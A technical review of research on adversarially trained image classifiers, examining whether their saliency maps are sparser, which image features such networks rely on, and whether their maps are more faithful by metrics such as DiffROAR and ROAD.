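The approximation covers one image and a small budget, and doesn't show what a trained network will look like. In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the trained network itself. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They study networks that minimise

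average loss + ε·V + λ·W

V measures how vulnerable the network is. It is the most that an allowed perturbation can raise the output for an image with label 0, or lower it for an image with label 1, divided by ε and averaged over the training images. W is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its strength.

The first two terms can add up to exactly the adversarial loss. Suppose the loss is the distance between output and label. If an image with label 0 has an output of 0.2, and perturbations can raise it to at most 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.2 and the second term adds 0.3. The sum is 0.5, which is the adversarial loss. For common loss functions, the match is only approximate.

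Lunk and colleagues let the number of training images and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero, with λ/ε approaching a fixed positive number α. The budget mustn't shrink too fast. One permitted choice is to have as many hidden units as images, n, and to set both ε and λ to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand images and 0.01 for a million. The trained networks (or at least a subsequence of them) then converge to a classifier f that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

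average of Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i| + α · complexity of f

The average is over images in the data distribution. This term appears because V, the reachable change divided by ε, approaches the sum of absolute derivatives as ε shrinks, as in the linear case. The complexity, called the Barron norm, is the smallest weight decay penalty of any network of this type, even an infinitely wide one, that computes the same function. A function that needs many large weights is complex by this measure.

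In the limit, adversarial training breaks ties between equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Inside a central square, both labels are equally likely at every point, so every way of dividing the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed random variation in the training data. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit on perturbations produced a boundary mostly parallel to the axes. Where the boundary is parallel to an axis, only one coordinate affects the classifier's output, so the gradient has one non-zero entry. With an ℓ2 limit, the boundary was roughly diagonal, so both coordinates affected the output.

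This theorem falls well short of covering deployed classifiers. It applies only to shallow networks with two classes, requires weight decay to stay in proportion to the budget, and covers only networks that come very close to minimising the objective, which real training may not do. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and to deep ResNets, but have not proved this.

### Smaller gradients and sparser ones

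They also tested deep networks directly, training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 five times per setting and using existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and left more of its entries below fixed thresholds, even when the limit was so small that it hardly affected accuracy.

Neither measure is enough to show sparsity. Dividing every derivative by ten would lower the norm and push more entries under a threshold, but the heatmap would look the same after rescaling. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. For a gradient g with d entries it is

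(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ are the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. With four entries, [1, 1, 1, 1] scores 0, [3, 4, 0, 0] scores 0.6 and [1, 0, 0, 0] scores 1. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget on both datasets, so the gradients did become sparser as well as smaller.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit changed the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and made the network more robust, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and even fell slightly as the budget grew. Weight decay alone had very little effect on sparsity. The ℓ2 result is the strongest experimental support for the theory, which predicts sparsity only for ℓ∞ limits. It also suggests that sparsity isn't what makes gradients trace objects, because Etmann and colleagues used an ℓ2 penalty and it still raised alignment.

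These maps are sparse only in a loose sense. On ImageNet, very few entries were exactly zero, although many were close to it. In a two-layer network trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the setting closest to the theorem, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. A map of Gaussian noise of the same size would score about 0.21. Hoyer sparsity can therefore rise without the map showing anything recognisable, and the maps' resemblance to objects must come from where the large values are.

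### Why a sparse gradient can still mislead

A sparse map is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the classifier, because sparsity depends only on the map. For example, a map with one randomly chosen bright pixel has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, the maximum.

In the three-pixel example, both gradient maps are correct because each marks the pixels its classifier uses, which are all three for the standard classifier and only one for the adversarially trained classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, perhaps including how much it relies on shape or background, so the sparser map does not explain the standard classifier.

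The maps can look convincing for wrong labels too, like Rudin's map of a dog for "transverse flute". Lunk and colleagues computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network produced noise, but the adversarially trained networks produced sparser and more structured maps for these labels as well. The test used only one photograph, and the network may have been using the marked pixels to reject the label "goldfish".

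The training objective may also create a problem, because it rewards a score that stays constant within the budget around each training image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks, unlike linear ones, can be constant there and still assign different labels elsewhere. Lunk and colleagues likewise expect the gradient to be zero for many images and sparse mainly for those near the decision boundary.

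Adversarial training could make gradient maps less faithful by making saturation more common. A score is saturated at an image if it stays constant around that image. In the earlier example, the decisive pixel had the value 2 and a gradient of zero, because the score stopped responding to it above 1. Changing that pixel by up to 1 leaves the score the same, so the classifier is robust to such changes, but the gradient map misses the pixel. Adversarial training could also make the maps more faithful, because a gradient that varies less from point to point may better predict the effect of larger changes. The sparsity results don't show which effect is stronger, because none of these experiments removed the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changed.

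## Which image features adversarially trained classifiers rely on

Suppose a standard network's gradient map is scattered over a dog and the lawn behind it, while an adversarially trained network's map marks only the dog. The second network may have learned to ignore the lawn, or it may still use the lawn even though its map no longer shows it. The maps can't show which is true, because inferring what a network uses from its map assumes the map is faithful. Researchers can instead alter the photographs, for example by replacing the lawn, and count how often each network still gives the right label.

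### Stylised, saturated and shuffled photographs

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on ResNet-18 networks. For each dataset they trained nine networks adversarially, with various attacks and budgets, and one in the standard way. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, which alone could affect the results, so they added an "underfit" network, a standard network with accuracy about as low as that of some adversarially trained ones.

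They altered the test photographs in three main ways. Stylising repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but keeps the large shapes. Saturation pushes each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, towards one of the extremes:

new value = 1/2 + sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2

At level p = 2 the image doesn't change. At level 8 a pixel value of 0.7 becomes 0.90, and at level 1,024 it becomes 0.999, so shading disappears and outlines remain. Shuffling cuts the photograph into a grid of patches and rearranges them, which keeps textures but breaks up shapes.

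The table gives accuracies in percent on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. The accuracies after alteration include only photographs that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

| Test photographs | Standard | Underfit | Adversarially trained (ℓ∞, ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Saturated, level 1,024 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 51.9 |
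| Shuffled, 2 by 2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 4 by 4 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| Shuffled, 8 by 8 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. The 2-by-2 shuffle supports this conclusion well. It leaves each quarter of the photograph intact, so a network that recognises an object by its parts should cope, but the adversarially trained network lost far more accuracy than the other two. The stylised photographs give weaker support. The adversarially trained network beat the standard network by only 3 points on them, compared with about 12 points on the smaller pictures of Tiny ImageNet. A larger perturbation budget didn't help, as a network trained with ε = 1 reached 22.1% on the stylised photographs.

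The largest difference came from a test in the paper's appendix. On photographs reduced to their low spatial frequencies, which look blurred, an adversarially trained network classified 71.1% correctly and the standard one 15.8%. On photographs reduced to their high frequencies, which carry fine detail, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%. It may therefore be more accurate to say that adversarially trained networks rely on coarse structure, which includes an animal's outline but also a broad band of green beneath it.

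Zhang and Zhu's SmoothGrad maps agreed with their accuracy tests. The adversarially trained networks' maps were sparser and followed the contours of objects, even in stylised and saturated photographs, while the standard networks' maps were noisy. Alone, the maps would have been weak evidence that the adversarially trained networks rely on shape, because an untrained network's gradient map can also trace outlines. The maps also could not have shown that a blurred photograph would be enough for classification.

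### Was texture the right contrast?

Zhang and Zhu started from the belief that standard convolutional networks rely on texture. This belief comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who made images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, whereas people tended to classify them by shape.

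Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead of combining two conflicting cues in one image. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts.

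By their own measurements, however, the treatments were not equally strong. The filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network may have coped better with the filter partly because about half the texture remained. The experiment does show that standard networks depend heavily on small-scale structure. Zhang and Zhu's results fit this, because their standard network also failed once the patches were small enough. Adversarial training is therefore better described as shifting a network's reliance from fine to coarse structure than from texture to shape.

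A common measure of "shape bias" is the share of images a network classifies by shape, out of those it classifies by either shape or texture. This share doesn't show how accurate the network is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognising textures. This objection doesn't apply to Zhang and Zhu, who report plain accuracies and found that accuracy on stylised photographs rose.

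The objection does apply to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which used images that pair one object's shape with another's texture. The adversarially trained network's shape bias was well below the human range on those images. This is only one network, but the result suggests that relying on shape more than a standard network does may not mean using shape as people do.

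### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an account of what adversarial training removes. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

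average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over permitted δ ] > 0

Suppose +1 means "dog" and −1 means "cat". A faint pattern in the fur has an average agreement of 0.5 with the label, but a permitted change can lower it by 0.8, to −0.3. The outline of the head has an average agreement of 0.4, which a permitted change can lower only to 0.3. Both features are useful, so ordinary training encourages the network to use the fur pattern as well as the outline. Under attack, the fur pattern points to the wrong label, so adversarial training discourages the network from using it. The weakest pixels in the earlier three-pixel example dropped out for the same reason.

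Their main experiment tests whether such brittle patterns help a network classify new photographs. They took each training image, chose a new class at random, and altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person.

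A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The visible objects had almost no connection with the new labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

The alterations might have carried a little visible information about the new class, so Ilyas and colleagues also chose the new class by a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects would then call real dogs cats in the test and do worse than chance, but the accuracy was still 43.7%.

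This experiment is about standard networks, and the evidence for adversarially trained ones comes from another dataset by Ilyas and colleagues. They made each image by starting from an unrelated one and changing it until it produced nearly the same activations as a given training image in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave a network that resisted attacks fairly well, but it gave almost no resistance when the images were built with a standard network. The features of the adversarially trained network evidently leave out much of what makes standard networks easy to fool.

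The account doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't exploit useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are useful. These disputes don't refute the relabelling result, but they make it risky to treat "non-robust feature" as a complete description of what adversarial training removes.

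Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't make sense of, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A speckled saliency map of a standard network may therefore accurately show what the network relies on. Adversarial training at least partly removes the reliance on such patterns.

However, a robust feature doesn't have to be on the object. If lawns predict dogs, a green lawn is a robust feature, because an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 can't turn it into a blue lake.

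### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested backgrounds directly. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, a dataset they call RIVAL10, and added random noise either to the object or to everything else. If a_b is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_f the accuracy with a noisy object and m the mean of the two, then

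relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_f) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

A network with 80% accuracy when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy gets 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The accuracy gap is divided by the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy, here 70%, because that maximum is smaller for networks that tolerate noise well.

Adversarially trained ResNets with an ℓ2 limit relied more on the background, relative to the object, than any other group tested, and much more than standard ResNets. Yet Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects about equally in all the networks.

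Noise destroys fine detail but leaves coarse structure, so a network that recognises a dog by its outline could tolerate noise on the dog and seem not to need it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. However, a flat grey background is itself unusual, so a test with real backgrounds would be more convincing.

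### Swapped backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with an ℓ2 limit on the perturbations and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. They used ImageNet-9 images in which each object is pasted onto a background from another photograph. In one version the background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. Because both versions contain pasted objects, the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network relies on the background matching the object's class.

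Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network of the same design, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For a ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, a random background removed 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The last layer of each network was retrained on Waterbirds images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, then lost more accuracy than the standard networks on birds with the wrong background. The losses on both datasets grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

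Low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the ℓ2 networks relied on backgrounds, although the study had no underfit control like Zhang and Zhu's. The largest ℓ2 budget reduced the ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. The largest ℓ∞ budget reduced it about as much, to 54.5%, but the ℓ∞ networks showed the effect far less consistently.

The researchers also report that adversarially trained networks did worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings, than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This result is harder to interpret because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, which would hurt a network that relies on outlines even if it ignored backgrounds.

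### Why the norm and the budget matter

The same paper explains the difference between the norms with a linear model. Suppose one number describes the object, another describes the background, and the two are equal in every training image. The score is their weighted sum. Weights of 1 and 0 then give the same training scores as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both.

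An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the three-pixel example. With an ℓ2 limit, the largest drop is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

| Weights for object and background | Worst fall, ℓ2 limit | Worst fall, ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 ε | 1.00 ε |
| 0.5 and 0.25, background values twice as large | 0.56 ε | 0.75 ε |

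If the network uses the background as well as the object, an attacker under an ℓ2 limit has to divide the budget between them. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both by the full ε, so the network gains nothing from using the background unless it varies on a larger scale than the object, which makes it harder to disguise.

In practice, the background predicts the class less reliably than the object does, so using it loses some accuracy. That loss becomes more worthwhile as the perturbation budget grows, which Moayeri and colleagues confirmed in simulations with five features. However, their theory treats object and background as separate inputs, and it doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider ResNets.

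They also showed that a shortcut can make a network more robust to adversarial attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint usually indicated which half of the classes an image belonged to, and trained networks on them in the ordinary way. The more closely the tint matched the label, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times a typical ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attack within that budget would have difficulty hiding it.

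### Maps that point to the object

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, reach the more favourable conclusion that adversarial training teaches networks to locate the object. They outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs by hand and divided the average importance of the object's pixels by that of the background pixels. The ratio was higher for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones with five of six saliency methods, the exception being guided backpropagation.

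This conclusion depends on the maps being faithful. Santos and colleagues deliberately left the photographs unaltered, so they inferred how the networks had changed from changes in the maps. The average per pixel can also mislead. Suppose a dog covers 10,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.0003 each, and a lawn covers 40,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.0001 each. The dog's average is three times the lawn's. Yet if the score is linear, brightening the whole lawn by 1 raises the score by 4, while brightening the whole dog by 1 raises it by only 3.

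Santos and colleagues object that Moayeri and colleagues reported no uncertainty estimates for their noise test and seem to have tested few adversarially trained networks. The first objection is fair. The later background-swapping tests on twenty networks partly answer the second, and they don't depend on noise or saliency maps. Where the results conflict, the background-swapping tests deserve more weight than the noise test.

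### Shape without the object

Results for newer networks also suggest that relying on shape is different from relying on the object. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, kept 76% of its accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' 6-by-6 shuffle, almost exactly as much as people did. But in the RIVAL10 noise tests, this kind of training made networks relatively more sensitive to backgrounds. Neither study included adversarially trained transformers or CLIP models, and Santos and colleagues tested no transformers, so it's unclear whether the findings about ResNets apply to them.

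In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, the adversarially trained network grouped images mainly by the scene they showed, as the standard network did. Networks trained on images modelled on the development of human sight instead grouped them by the shape of the object.

Adversarially trained networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure than standard networks do, and the altered photographs support this well. But coarse structure can belong to the background, so it isn't generally true that these networks "look at the object". ResNets trained with an ℓ2 limit used the background more than standard ResNets did, and the results for ℓ∞ limits are mixed. A developer who sees a clean outline of a dog in such a network's saliency map still has to replace the lawn in the photograph to find out whether the prediction depends on it.

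## Whether maps of adversarially trained classifiers are more faithful

A classifier that relies on the lawn behind a dog can still have a faithful saliency map, as long as the map marks the lawn. Knowing which features an adversarially trained network uses therefore doesn't settle whether its maps are faithful. Its gradients look cleaner than a standard network's. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, 2021) tested whether the largest gradients also fall on more informative pixels.

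### DiffROAR

Their test, DiffROAR, extends ROAR, the method of removing pixels and retraining. They rank each image's pixels by the size of the input gradient. From the original images they make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They then train a new network on each dataset and compare the two on test images treated in the same way:

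DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the new networks reach 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 45% with the bottom tenth, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
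|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | Above zero | Higher still |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | About zero | Above zero |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Below zero if k is under about 40% | Above zero |
| ImageNet-10 (ten groups of ImageNet classes), ResNet18 | Below zero if k is under about 40% | Above zero |

Larger perturbation budgets raised the scores further. Three other convolutional networks also scored higher after adversarial training than after standard training. With 20% of the pixels kept, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training.

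DiffROAR has the same main weakness as ROAR, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Both methods assume that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. The shape of the mask could also reveal the class, as it can in ROAR. But at k = 50%, the top and bottom masks are exact complements, so they reveal the same information. The adversarially trained networks still scored above zero at that setting, so mask leakage can't fully explain their scores.

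Shah and colleagues also ran the test on the original networks, without retraining. The ResNets showed the same contrast, but in the fully connected networks the standard gradients passed too. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the masked images being unnatural. They may be right, but the evidence for fully connected networks then depends on retraining.

### BlockMNIST

The BlockMNIST dataset was built to get around these doubts by making the decisive region known. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square crossed by diagonals and carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

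Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting the whole null block to zero changed almost no predictions. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the false highlight to "feature leakage", in which the gradient marks places where other images in the dataset have their digit. They tested this by training standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients then marked only the digit, although the null block looked the same as before.

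They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each image has d blocks. One block from the first half, chosen at random, contains the signal, and every block contains a little noise. The network has a single hidden layer of unlimited width. If training converges, the resulting classifier's smallest margin on the data is as large as possible. One such classifier has a gradient of equal size in every block of the first half, whichever block holds the signal, and a gradient of zero in the second half.

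Suppose each image is ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers is always right, but its gradient is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] for every image, so the gradient doesn't show which of the five numbers held the label.

This classifier is easy to attack. If the label is 1 and an attacker lowers every number by 0.35, the sum falls from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the answer is wrong. A safer classifier ignores small values:

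s = Σ_i [ReLU(3x_i − 1) − ReLU(−3x_i − 1)]

where the sum runs over the first five numbers. The signal contributes 2 and the zeros contribute nothing. After the same attack, the signal still contributes 0.95 and the other four numbers subtract 0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and the answer is right. The gradient is now 3 at the signal and 0 everywhere else.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget near 0.5 leads to a classifier of this form, but they could prove only the half of their theory that concerns standard networks. When they trained a network on the ten-number images with a budget of 0.35, its map did mark only the signal.

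### Is leakage unfaithful?

The leaked gradient is correct if importance means the effect of a tiny change, because raising any of the first five numbers would raise the sum, but wrong if it means the effect of removal, because four of those numbers are already zero. Shah and colleagues grant that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but object that people read a heatmap as showing what mattered in this image. Someone who saw the null block lit up would think that the crossed square had influenced the answer. In the safer classifier, both definitions of importance give the same result, since the number with the non-zero gradient is also the only one whose removal lowers the score. Adversarial training can make a gradient map more faithful in this more precise sense.

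Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value would also remove the leak from the ten-number example, but it doesn't work if the irrelevant region contains bright pixels. On BlockMNIST, Integrated Gradients also marked the null block when applied to standard networks, as did SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. With adversarially trained networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the null block, and only on the ResNet18.

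If occlusion marked the null block, covering parts of that block must have changed the score, even if the label stayed the same. Some of the supposed leakage may therefore be a real but slight influence on the standard network's logit, which a faithful map would have to show.

### Sparser maps with lower scores

Gong and colleagues ran DiffROAR on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an EfficientNet. They averaged the score over values of k from 10% to 90% and over three training runs. The table shows their results for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit.

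| Budget | DiffROAR (points) | Sparsity (Gini index) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.81 | 46.5% | 89.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.95 | 56.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.12 | 62.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 65.5% | 78.9% |

The smallest budget raised DiffROAR by about one point without reducing accuracy. At larger budgets, the maps kept getting sparser but DiffROAR lost most of that gain, so sparsity is a poor guide to how informative the marked pixels are. The drop also conflicts with Shah and colleagues' finding that DiffROAR rises steadily with budget. The differences are small, though, and Gong and colleagues give no error margins for them. With their limit on whole blocks of pixels, networks trained with the two larger budgets scored below the standard network.

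The gain was larger on artificial images where the pixels that distinguished the classes were known. The share of those pixels that the gradient map marked rose from 44% to 65%, and the share of marked pixels that were correct rose from 16% to 31%. This test assumes that the network used all the distinguishing pixels, but it may not have.

### Twelve networks and nine methods

Most of this evidence concerns input gradients. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, covered more kinds of map. They took five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and added two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, a procedure called AdvProp. For each network they computed maps of 2,000 photographs with nine methods:

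- **Gradient methods:** the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP.
- **CAM-type methods:** CAM and Grad-CAM.
- **Masking methods:** RISE, LIME and two that search for the most influential mask.

The main comparison used photographs that both the standard and the adversarially trained versions of each architecture classified correctly. Adversarial training significantly improved the localisation scores of the gradient methods. It made no significant difference to the scores of the CAM-type or masking methods, and the CAM-type maps of the two versions looked alike for most images. On a random sample of photographs, including ones the networks got wrong, the masking methods did better on the standard networks than on the adversarially trained ones.

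These scores measure plausibility, but one would expect the same null result for CAM if they measured faithfulness. In a network that ends with pooling and one linear layer, CAM's attribution to the cells of the last feature maps is already exact, so adversarial training can't improve it. It could only change how well each cell represents the pixels beneath it, which the study didn't test.

### Why insertion and deletion disagree

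Insertion and deletion are closer to tests of faithfulness, but the standard networks always scored better on insertion and the adversarially trained ones always scored better on deletion. The table shows the ResNet-50 results, averaged over eight methods. The AdvProp column gives results for the versions with one and five attack steps.

| ResNet-50 | Standard | Adversarially trained | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
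| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.778 / 0.796 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.057 | 0.112 / 0.121 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.15% | 56.25% | 77.31% / 77.01% |

The contradiction arises because the networks differ in starting confidence, as the first row shows. If deleting pixels lowers each network's probability in a straight line to zero, the area under the curve is half the starting confidence, or 0.445 for the standard network and 0.28 for the adversarially trained one. The deletion test then favours the adversarially trained network and the insertion test favours the standard one, even though the maps are equally good. Across networks, Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between mean confidence and mean deletion score. They advise against using either test to compare networks that differ much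 in confidence.

A rough correction is to divide each score by the network's mean confidence. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 then does better than the standard one on both insertion (0.89 against 0.82) and deletion (0.10 against 0.12). After the same correction, adversarially trained versions do better on insertion for all five architectures and on deletion for all but GoogLeNet. But these are ratios of averages over many methods, and networks also differ in how they respond to half-empty images. Testing each network separately with a random order of removal would show how much of the advantage comes from the maps.

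The AdvProp networks are a cleaner comparison because they are about as confident as the standard one. Their maps scored better on insertion and slightly worse on deletion. So when confidence is nearly equal, the evidence that adversarial training makes maps more faithful is mixed, although AdvProp is also milder than training on adversarial images alone.

### What is known about Score-CAM

Nourelahi and colleagues did not include Score-CAM, and there seems to be no published test of it on adversarially trained classifiers. The results for CAM and Grad-CAM suggest that Score-CAM's localisation might not change much, but it gets its weights from the network's scores on masked photographs, so lower confidence could affect it directly. If the weights are a softmax of probabilities over channels, masked photographs that score 0.9 and 0.1 get weights in a ratio of 2.2. If a less confident network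 scores them 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is only 1.5. The heatmap would then be closer to a plain sum of the feature maps, even though the same region still scored highest.

### A 2026 test with ROAD

The most recent study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), trained convolutional networks on three datasets in the standard way, adversarially, and adversarially with an added smoothing step. It compared the networks on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. Its faithfulness score is the average fall in the network's output when ROAD's neighbour fill replaces the most salient pixels first, so a higher score is better.

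| Dataset and training | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | ROAD, plain gradient | Sparsity, plain gradient (Gini index) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 79.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 80.5% |
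| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 80.8% |
| ImageNette, standard | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 96.3% |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 70.8% |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 66.6% |

Adversarial training made Integrated Gradients maps more faithful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradient maps barely improved on any dataset, even where they became much sparser.

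An adversarially trained network's predictions might also degrade faster whichever pixels are removed, which would raise its ROAD score even if the map were no more faithful. This general fragility should have raised the plain gradient's score too, but on ImageNette that score stayed at 0.13, while the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.33 to 0.40 on the same network and images. At least part of the gain for Integrated Gradients therefore probably reflects a more faithful map.

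The weak result for plain gradients on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the large improvement measured there with DiffROAR. DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the marked pixels, while ROAD measures how removing them affects the original network. Mumuni and Mumuni note that such metrics commonly disagree even about which saliency method is best. ROAD is the more direct evidence of faithfulness to the original network, and it supports a much smaller claim.

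### Steadier under noise, less steady by another measure

Maps from the adversarially trained networks also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. But they did worse on relative output stability, a measure where lower is better. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value among nearby images with the same label. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised the measure from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette.

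Bhusal and colleagues read this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, because the explanation can change even when the prediction hardly does. But the measure can also get worse when the map becomes steadier, if the logits become steadier by a larger factor. For example, a small change to an image might alter a standard network's map by 40% and its logits by 0.2, a ratio of 2, but alter an adversarially trained network's map by 25% and its logits by 0.1, a ratio of 2.5. The measure also penalizes sparse maps, because it divides each pixel's change by its original value. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, even though the difference is invisible in the heatmap.

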